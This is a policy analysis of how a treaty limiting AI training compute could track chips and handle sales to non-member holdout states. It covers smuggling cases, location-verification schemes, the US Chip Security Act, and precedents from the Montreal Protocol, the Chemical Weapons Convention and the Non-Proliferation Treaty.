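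The size of leak a treaty can tolerate therefore depends on its limit, so a registry that is good enough for one treaty may be useless for another. This is not a reason to prefer a high limit. MIRI chose a low one because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ can tolerate leaks partly because it allows very large runs. Such a treaty may also have other rules that even a small leak would be enough to break. *A Narrow Path*, for example, would require a licence for clusters faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s at the speed assumed here.

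Better algorithms would also shrink the share of chips that a supplier can safely lose. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips will do next year what takes 3,000 today.

### Is one holdout as bad as many?

A single holdout may be enough to reopen a smuggling route, because a smuggler needs only one country that doesn't track chips. Smugglers tend to change routes when one country tightens its rules, so closing nine of ten such countries may send the traffic through the last. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that a holdout gives member states somewhere to cheat, for instance by secretly moving forbidden research there. The holdout also has to be monitored, and small countries' share of that cost would be the largest relative to their economies.

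I think this is right about small leaks and mostly wrong about large ones, because one country's chip purchases look strange once they are large enough. At MIRI's 2025 figure of roughly $31,000 per H100, the example's 20,000 chips would cost about $625 million a year. They would also need some 20 megawatts of power, since an H100 draws 700 watts and Koopmanschap and Barten allow about a kilowatt per chip once the rest of the server and the cooling are included.

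A small but ambitious country could manage to import 20,000 chips a year, but it would find it much harder to explain importing 200,000. Ten holdouts that each bought 20,000 chips a year and passed on 5 per cent would together leak 10,000, while each looked like a modest customer. A single holdout leaking as many at the same rate would have to import $6 billion of chips a year and find 200 megawatts to run them. It could import fewer and resell a larger share, but then its data centres would be conspicuously empty.

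The simple model also has a weakness in that it treats the share of chips sent on as fixed. Suppose a country has a real use for 19,000 chips. If it buys 20,000, 5 per cent are surplus, but if it buys 40,000, more than half are. The leak probably grows faster than sales once sales exceed what local buyers can use, so a supplier should first estimate local demand.

It is hard to estimate how many chips a holdout could import if it rents out computing power, because its customers could be anywhere. If the $4.6 billion of goods that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported in a year had all been H100s at MIRI's price, they would have come to nearly 150,000 chips. Wherever the hardware ended up, a single company in a middle-sized country was able to order it, and its business was to serve customers abroad. There is a limit to how many chips one holdout could import, but it may be far above the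 number that a strict treaty could tolerate losing.

The number of holdouts is a poor measure of the danger. Scher and Thiergart argue that when fewer countries have the computing capacity for forbidden work, fewer need to agree for a treaty to hold. By the same reasoning, one holdout that can buy chips would matter more than fifty that cannot.

### What outsiders could still see

Suppliers would start with shipping records. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor can match an export licence against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. For a shipment to a holdout, the first three come from the supplier's side or the airline, but the warehouse log depends on the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald expect these checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

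Trade statistics could reveal a large leak, as China's figures did for servers from Malaysia, if the receiving country reported its imports honestly. They would probably not reveal a small one, because a thousand H100s cost about $31 million, which could fall within the ordinary errors of customs data.

A small leak would also go unnoticed in the totals unless the first inventory was very thorough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A leak of 1,000 chips would add a tenth of a per cent to that.

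Electricity use can help expose a holdout that greatly overstates how many chips it is running. If it claims to be running 20,000 chips and its data centres draw one megawatt, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else. But if it has sent only 5 per cent of them elsewhere, the load falls from 20 megawatts to 19, which a quiet week could also cause. To measure the load properly, outsiders would also need the local utility's records, which a holdout has no duty to provide.

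Finding the diverted chips would be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single piece of open research, in which a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

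Spies and informants would probably matter most. Baker found that routine inspections were not the main source of information in any of the four countries where international inspectors had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the inspectors acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq they had exceptional powers after its defeat in the Gulf War. Inspectors would have even less evidence of AI chips, because uranium enrichment releases particles they can detect at a distance and computing does not.

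Members also could not send inspectors to check whether a tip about a holdout was true. They could still cut off sales, impose sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, take stronger action as a last resort.

### A second chance in the cheating state

If the diverted chips stay in the holdout or go to another one, the treaty's inspectors have no access to them. If they go to a member state, that state has broken the treaty by hiding them, and its territory is open to inspection.

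Baker's proposed system would have at least five layers of detection. At least two are meant to stop chips from reaching undeclared places, at least two more are meant to find chips that get there, and the last relies on human sources such as interviews and tips. Selling through a holdout gets a smuggler past the layers that guard factories and declared sites. Inspectors could still watch for purchases of cooling and power equipment, count the chips in declared data centres, and compare serial numbers with the register. A smuggled chip hidden among registered ones would have a serial number that did not belong there, and inspectors could use the supplier's records to identify which holdout had bought it.

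This should work fairly well against a private smuggler in a country whose government wants to catch him. Customs officers can stop the shipment at the border, and police can trace the payments. It is much less reassuring if the government is the buyer, because the government controls the customs service and can tell the police not to investigate. Foreign inspectors would then have to find a site of perhaps one megawatt, with evidence strong enough to justify a challenge inspection.

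The MIRI draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each member's territory, and lets officials search vehicles leaving the site while they wait for access. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so its two initial members, the United States and China, could each block an inspection of themselves. That would remove the second chance of detection in the two countries best able to use a secret stock of chips. They would still have their own intelligence services to check on each other, and a refusal would be informative.

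## Must suppliers keep refusing to sell to states outside the registry?

If members may sell to a holdout, the registry loses track of chips even when everyone in the member states obeys the rules. The obvious fix is supplier denial, meaning that members refuse to sell AI chips to states that stay out. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips without a registry, but smugglers have probably got several hundred thousand H100-equivalents there anyway, so denial alone has a poor record. The argument for keeping denial under a treaty is that it would stop legal sales to holdouts, while the registry would make smuggling harder.

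### Why each rule needs the other

If a treaty requires only registration, a member can let 1,000 chips go to a holdout and still have complete records. If members must also refuse such sales, an owner can routinely close an entry only by having the chip's destruction certified. Any other gap in the register means that somebody broke a rule, and inspectors know which owner to ask. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield calls for a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder answers for a diverted chip, which would give each company a reason to check the next buyer. Today the companies at the top of the chain have much less reason to check, because they are liable only if they knew that a reseller meant to divert the chips.

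Refusing to sell to states outside the registry is not enough, because a permitted buyer can resell the chips after the seller has lost track of them. Gigabyte had its export permits, a customer in a permitted country and a signed promise, but its rack still ended up in Shanghai. MIRI's draft would track chips from the factory to a declared data centre, including in resellers' warehouses, where they tend to go missing today.

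A common objection is that refusing to sell encourages smuggling, because it makes chips worth more in the places that cannot buy them. Belfield conceded this in 2024 but thought the amount of diversion insignificant. Later estimates are hard to reconcile with that, though Nvidia still takes a similar view. In October 2026 it called the known diversion a drop in the ocean compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of that capacity.

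All these figures describe denial without tracking, so they can't be used to estimate how much would leak if a registry also tracked the chips. But the price premium would persist under a treaty, and so would the temptation for a warehouse manager or customs officer in a member state to help smugglers. Unrestricted sales would remove that temptation, but only by letting the holdout legally buy the chips that smugglers now have to steal.

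### What the two rules together leave open

Refusing to sell chips to a holdout does nothing about the ones it already has. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That is a good argument about a race, in which a state with old chips falls behind, but a poor one about a treaty with a fixed training limit. An H100 bought in 2023 will do the same arithmetic in 2030, and better algorithms will achieve more with each operation.

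Only breakdowns would shrink the stock, and they may be rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a holdout with 20,000 chips would still have about 19,600 after four years. Chips may fail faster as they age, and a holdout might struggle to get spare parts, so this probably overstates how many would survive. But MIRI's expectation that holdouts' chips will soon wear out also looks optimistic. It is safer to assume that denial will only stop a holdout's stock from growing.

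A second gap concerns careless members. MIRI's draft requires an assessment of diversion risk before a member can buy chipmaking equipment, but not before it can buy chips. A member with weak customs controls would start with the same presumption of approval as one with a good record. Negotiators could change this fairly easily by making each approval depend on the buyer's last inventory.

The draft would help indirectly by letting the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues intend the cap to stop members from building up enough chips to develop superintelligence quickly if they withdraw. It would also leave fewer surplus chips in countries that cannot guard them. If tracking proved hopeless, their fallback is to stop making new AI chips altogether, which would end diversion of new chips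 but also give up everything useful those chips could do.

### The drafts that keep denial

Article VI of MIRI's draft forbids members to sell or transfer AI chips without authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body. Sales between members have a presumption of approval. Sales to non-member states, or to companies and other organisations outside the member states, have a presumption of denial, so the Body refuses them without a special reason to allow them. The draft gives no examples of such a reason. Any deal to supply a holdout would depend on this exception, and if negotiators leave it vague, chipmakers will lobby to widen it.

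The same article also covers "non-AI advanced computer chips". Members could trade these freely with each other but could sell them to non-members only if the agency authorised and tracked the sales. Scher and colleagues leave the definitions to an annex. The rule is probably there because people can train models on processors sold for other purposes. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the servers in the Earthmade case allegedly included RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips. Nvidia sells those chips mainly for gaming.

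Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres. If the annex defined "advanced" that way, this rule would therefore cover more than a hundred times as many chips as the rule on AI chips, including the processors in phones and laptops. The agency could approve most of them with a general permission, but it would still have to track them. Belfield leaves non-AI chips out of his own proposal.

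That proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would have members withhold large quantities of state-of-the-art chips from any state without safeguards that an International AI Agency had found adequate. A state could sign, fail its assessment and lose its supply, then fix the problem and get it back. Belfield would build the agreement out of existing export controls in four steps:

1. Chips get unique IDs and companies report transfers to a registry.
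2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, which auditors check at random.
3. New chips must have security features such as location checks.
4. Members extend the refusal to every state outside the agency.

He suggests that the registry could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would account for much of the production and many of the largest purchases. But the diversion allegations concern firms outside that group, such as Megaspeed, Aperia and the unnamed Malaysian customer.

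Belfield also does not define a "large" quantity, and the sensible figure depends on what the treaty forbids. He has in mind regulation that begins at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 3,200 H100s running for a year at the speed MIRI assumes. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take only 32, so an exemption for small orders would let a state buy enough chips to reach that limit.

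Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. The loss of export customers would put some pressure even on a holdout that needed no foreign chips. The import rule looks hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot see whether a company used AI to design a gearbox. The body might also hesitate to withdraw a state's certificate over one data centre's violations, because that would punish every firm in the country.

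### Haves, have-nots and suppliers who break ranks

Critics of nuclear non-proliferation have long complained that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent losing access.

The complaint is weaker against MIRI's draft than against the nuclear treaty. Any member could buy chips, and all members would face the same training limit, including the United States and China. But only those two countries would initially sit on the Executive Council, so they would control the chip supply even of a state that stayed out because it distrusted them both.

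Refusal also gives a holdout a reason to make its own chips. In 2024 Belfield thought that success at this was years if not decades away, but a year later Scher and colleagues acknowledged that China already had an emerging supply chain producing notable chips. The concern matters little for most countries, which could not build a chip industry on any timescale relevant to a treaty. For China, the question is whether selling it chips would make it stop producing its own. Washington has let Nvidia sell H200s there since December 2025, but Bessent says China has ordered few. That is one politician's account of one year, but it gives little support to the idea that sales would stop a country determined to make its own chips.

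The most practical worry is that a supplier will defect. Belfield says only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in his agreement. That is a small group to coordinate, but each state would give up money by refusing to sell.

A supplier's policy can change quickly. Within about a year, the United States went from refusing chip sales to China to approving large ones, then most of the way back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nothing had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. Congress is now close to writing a ban on the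 better Blackwell class into law.

A treaty would make defection easier to detect, because monitors would count chips at the factory and the agency would have to approve each sale abroad, but defection would still be profitable.

### A holdout can use its chips at home

The danger discussed so far is that a holdout passes chips on. Under a strict treaty, it is also dangerous for a holdout to keep them, because it has not agreed to any training limit. At the speed MIRI assumes, 20,000 H100s in a declared data centre in a holdout state would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, and the company running them would break no rule.

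A condition that only keeps the chips in place, such as a tracking device or an inventory, would stop diversion but leave the holdout free to do what the treaty exists to prevent. Under MIRI's limit, a conditional sale therefore makes sense only if someone also monitors how the buyer uses the chips. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 20,000 chips would need about a year and seven months to reach it, and keeping them in place might be enough.

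### Selling to one inspected data centre

A supplier could sell to a holdout on condition that the chips go to one named data centre whose operator accepts inspections. The United States already has a similar scheme, in which BIS approves certain foreign data centres as "validated end users" that must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Reporting twice a year would be far too slow for a strict treaty, since 1,000 missing H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days.

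Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks on exported chips that governments or companies could put in place within about a year. Six of them check location. The table gives their effectiveness ratings and what each check would require of a buyer in a state outside the registry.

| Check | Effectiveness | What the buyer must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Little beyond ordinary paperwork |
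| On-site inspection | High | Inspectors among the racks |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Secure cameras in the building |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs |
| Random return requests | High | Sending named chips away at short notice |
| Timed location signals | High | New firmware and a network connection |

The ratings assume that American export controls apply and that BIS or an accredited auditor does the checking. No such auditors exist yet, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million budget the administration has requested for BIS would close its resource gap. They also think smugglers could evade any single method, so they advise combining several.

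On-site inspectors can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check in advance who will guide them, test that the machines work, and examine the labels for tampering. Stickers are easy to forge, so the stronger test is to switch a chip on and check that it responds using the secret cryptographic key built into it. Video inspection is cheaper, but an operator could now replace the live feed with one that an AI system generates on the spot. Auditors can make that harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code.

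Random return requests avoid the need for an on-site visit. The inspecting body picks serial numbers from its records and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate by an established courier. Staff there check the chips and send them back. Baker's sampling formula applies here too, so 45 requests would give the same assurance as 45 on-site checks. Data centres swap out faulty chips anyway, and the inspecting body could lend replacements. The method needs a list of who owns which chip, so outside a treaty somebody would first have to build part of a registry. A cheat could also move a missing chip's identifier onto another chip.

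All these checks depend on the buyer's consent, and the buyer depends on its government. A member that expelled inspectors would break the treaty, while a holdout would at most break a sales contract and would still have the chips.

Inspecting the named site also cannot stop a holdout from using new chips to free up old ones. Suppose a holdout has 5,000 old H100s running ordinary AI services. It buys 5,000 more for an inspected data centre, moves the services there, and now has 5,000 idle chips that nobody is watching, enough to pass MIRI's limit in little more than two days. Inspectors would find every chip the suppliers sold in its proper place, doing permitted work. To prevent this, the holdout would have to put its old chips under inspection too, and by then it would have accepted most of what membership requires.

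### Selling chips that report where they are

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server at a known location sends it a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within three milliseconds comes from no more than about 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype of a basic version on H100 chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with the chipmakers' profits.

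Busy networks and slow computers can delay replies even from chips at approved sites, so the server has to accept fairly slow ones, and a smuggler can use the extra time to reply from a distant site. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip package and timing its replies from a private mobile mast at each approved site, which bypasses the owner's computers. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, whereas ordinary 5G needed a distance of 2,000 kilometres to do the same. They simulated one device per cell and left out some parts of the design. Chips without the radio could not use the system.

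With any of these methods, a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so a chip in a shipping crate won't respond, and neither will one running in a sealed-off room in another country. Scher and Thiergart add that an attacker who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a separate study, expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret.

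One way to handle a chip that loses contact is to make it stop working. In Belfield's version, a small processor on the chip needs a regularly renewed certificate from outside, and without it the chip slows down or shuts off. Rajaraman and colleagues propose short, renewable leases, so that a missed signal would pause an honest owner's work without destroying anything. Either design would make selling to a holdout much safer, since members could switch off the chips if they detected a banned training run or if the holdout expelled inspectors. But it would also let foreign governments shut down part of the holdout's economy, which is unlikely to appeal to a state that refused to join a treaty to protect its independence.

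### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a weaker version for US exports. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the House version had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

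On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the measure in the final bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one like it every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act's wording leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and qualifies that requirement with "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be a location signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move things before the auditors arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest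 this is a fair worry. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option, and those could amount to little more than the signed promises buyers already give.

The quoted requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would apparently come under it only when they were next re-exported or transferred, which a smuggler would not report. Infobae also notes that the Act would help officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before operating.

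Industry accounts conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but they never put that in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

Nvidia has since decided to require overseas cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tracking software Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing and that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

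Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's server that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove their identity cryptographically through it, so H100s and H200s, which make up most of the servers in the Chinese loan filings, cannot. Rajaraman and colleagues add that whoever runs the server can switch the program off or delete it. It will probably catch careless owners and make more work for dishonest ones, but a treaty could not rely on it in a state that refuses to join.

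### Renting instead of selling

Members could rent chips to holdouts instead of selling them. The chips would stay in a member's data centre, in the registry and under inspection, and members would keep them if relations broke down. This is the only alternative to refusal that lets inspectors watch how customers use the chips without needing the holdout's permission.

MIRI's draft already allows such rentals, and its training rules would apply to the customers. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the customer would have to open its training code and data to the agency, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. A company from a holdout would therefore be following the treaty's rules for each job it ran on rented chips. Many companies would not mind this for routine work, but few would want to show their code and data to two foreign governments,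 and a holdout's army certainly would not. Rentals would therefore reduce the demand for exported chips but not end it.

Customers who only want to run existing models need much less supervision. With 2025 methods, training needs far faster links between chips than running an existing model does, so the agency could restrict the links and rent to almost anyone. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything else. Groups that size would be too large for MIRI's limit, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months. Inspectors would need smaller groups or a way to spot a customer who keeps one job running for weeks.

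The harder problem is knowing who the customer is. A company could rent through front companies or split a job among several providers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing power that cloud providers supply to customers as only moderately effective. American policy is moving against rental to Chinese firms. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package, includes provisions to stop them from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. A ban makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power, but a registry treaty has a different aim and would give up a useful bargain if it copied the ban.

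### How many chips could suppliers safely sell?

Suppliers need not refuse all sales to states outside the registry if the treaty's compute limit is high. They could cap the number of chips in those states at a level too low for anyone there to finish a banned run within a year. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap would be about 32,000 H100-equivalents. For 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be a few hundred at most, too few to justify administering a cap, so suppliers should refuse all sales under treaties with limits that low.

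Even the highest ceiling, 32,000 chips, would have to cover all holdouts together, because four of them with 10,000 chips each could pool their chips and exceed it. Suppliers would then have to ration sales among countries that have nothing in common except staying out. The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year, it would have to drop to about 11,000 chips after one year and 3,600 after two, but suppliers cannot take back chips they have sold.

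The ceiling must also count chips that holdouts already own. In one year, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone imported goods worth as much as nearly 150,000 H100s. If a country like Malaysia stayed out of the registry and still had even a quarter of that many chips, it would already be over the ceiling, and no further sales to it would be safe.

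## How have earlier treaties handled trade with non-members?

Governments have already had to decide whether members of an agreement could sell certain goods to states that stayed out. They have done so for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, ingredients of poison gas, nuclear material and rough diamonds. Their rules ranged from banning all such sales to allowing them in return for a signed promise.

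De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it, so its rules on trade with outsiders bind only its members. These rules give outsiders a reason to join and stop them from profiting while members hold back. A chip registry would also need such rules to keep its records complete.

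### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The 1987 Montreal Protocol commits its members to phasing out CFCs, halons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original trade clause, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4*, gave members one year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing these chemicals from non-members. Its export ban, which began in 1993, was weak because it bound only developing-country members. The industrial countries that made most CFCs could have kept selling to non-members. UNEP's amended *Article 4* extends the ban to every member.

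The Protocol also discouraged these exports through the way it counts consumption. It limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and exported 30 had consumed 70. From 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if those 30 tonnes went to a non-member, the country's consumption was counted as 100. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the aim was to make exporters persuade their customers to join. A chip treaty could copy this by counting every chip sold to a non-member against the exporting country's quota, but MIRI's draft has only a worldwide production cap, which negotiators would first have to divide among countries.

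Members of the Montreal Protocol also banned imports from non-members if the goods contained the main CFCs or halons, as some refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols did. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 the treaty's technical experts advised against it, because the solvents left no detectable trace and the cost of testing other goods would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods whose supply chains involve AI would run into the same difficulty.

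Members may trade with an outsider despite the bans if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted its data. A state can therefore keep its trade without joining if it phases out the chemicals. Conversely, a member that has not accepted the controls on a newly added chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. With a similar rule, a chip treaty could lower its registration threshold later without letting members that reject the change keep full access to chips.

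### Why the holdouts joined

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 had ratified it. It entered into force on that date, whereas the nuclear test-ban treaty, which 44 named states must ratify, never has. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 members. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people and no significant producers. UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) reports that Timor-Leste was the last state to join, bringing the total to 196.

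South Korea gives the best evidence that the trade bans helped. The OECD reports that its output of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. South Korea also expected to spend much more on adapting than the treaty's fund for developing countries would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992, a year before the members gave up the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, so a threat they never carried out may have helped to persuade it.

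India and China made clear that they would join the Montreal Protocol only if rich countries helped to pay, and few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting of 1990. That meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and received another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then rose quickly. The OECD concluded that nobody can separate the effect of the money from the effect of the bans on trade with non-members. It did describe a plausible sequence in which the Fund brought in India and China, and the bans then left smaller non-members with hardly anyone to trade the restricted goods with.

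Later evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman found that countries ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster when they liberalised trade, and faster still when their trade agreements included commitments to the Protocol. However, these findings concern regional trade agreements, not Article 4 of the Protocol, and governments that sign such agreements may already be more supportive of the treaty.

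### The black market in CFCs

Smugglers mostly worked through member states. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group whose investigators posed as buyers, traces the first big wave to Russia in *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). European brokers bought new CFCs there, labelled them as recycled to exempt them from the limits, and shipped them towards Latin America and the Caribbean through American ports. Many of the shipments never left the United States. American officials estimated that smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of one CFC in 1994 and 1995. One Florida shipping company imported more than 3,000 tonnes and claimed in its filings that it had re-exported them.

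China then replaced Russia as the main source of smuggled CFCs. Developing-country members had extra time to phase out CFCs, so Chinese factories could legally produce them while European ones were closing. In the late 1990s a kilogram of CFC-12 cost about $2 in China and sold for $35 in the European Union as "recycled" material. The gap arose because the treaty set different deadlines for different members, so it did not depend on any country staying outside the treaty.

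A small country can serve as a conduit for smuggling, as Nepal did for CFCs bound for India. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent and Nepal at 5 per cent, so traders sent sealed containers across India to Nepal, unpacked them and smuggled the cylinders back, often by handcart. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes over about 18 months, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Most of these CFCs had passed through Dubai's free trade zone.

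Members of the Montreal Protocol banned CFC imports from non-members in 1990. In 1997 they agreed to license all imports and exports, including trade among themselves, so that customs services could compare records. A chip treaty on MIRI's model would begin with both controls. Licensing helped, but traders still relabelled CFC cylinders. In 2005 a Chinese firm that had used up its export licence offered CFCs packaged as another refrigerant to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency. By then China was closing its CFC plants three years early, with money from the Multilateral Fund. These closures cut off the supply, which licensing could not do.

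### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules, with looser rules on trade with non-members for chemicals that have more industrial uses. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, to non-members. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. For three years after the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members that provided an end-use certificate. Since 29 April 2000, members may trade them only with each other.

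Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Members may still sell these to non-members, but the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and that nobody will transfer them again. It must also state the type, quantity and end use of the chemicals and the users' names and addresses. This certificate is better than the compliance forms in the Gigabyte and Earthmade cases because it comes from a government rather than a company. But the Convention's inspectors have no right to check it inside a non-member. The members agreed to reconsider the certificate rule after five years, and they have never replaced it with a ban.

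All but a handful of states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The long-standing exceptions were Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which had not signed, and Israel, which signed but did not ratify. The treaty's ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members probably mattered most in the United States. While the Senate was debating ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The warning is evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that trade decided the vote, because the industry had supported the treaty for years and many senators cared more about security.

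The ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members did not persuade the governments most attached to chemical weapons to join. Syria joined in September 2013, 13 years after the ban began and a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear arsenal, which a chemical trade ban does not affect.

Syria also bought useful chemicals legally. In 2013 the German government told parliament that it had licensed more than 100 tonnes of chemicals for Syria between 2002 and 2006, including hydrogen fluoride, which has many civilian uses but is also an ingredient of sarin. The government said it had no sign that Syria had misused them. Hydrogen fluoride is on none of the Convention's three schedules, so the trade ban did not apply. Gaming processors would pose a similar problem for a chip treaty.

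### Nuclear exports and the exemption for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets members supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any state it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, including non-members, as long as the material comes under international safeguards (Article III.2). A non-member could therefore buy a reactor and admit inspectors to it while keeping them out of its other nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan both ran inspected reactors alongside uninspected facilities. Similarly, a compute treaty that let members sell chips to one inspected data centre in a non-member state could leave that state's other data centres uninspected.

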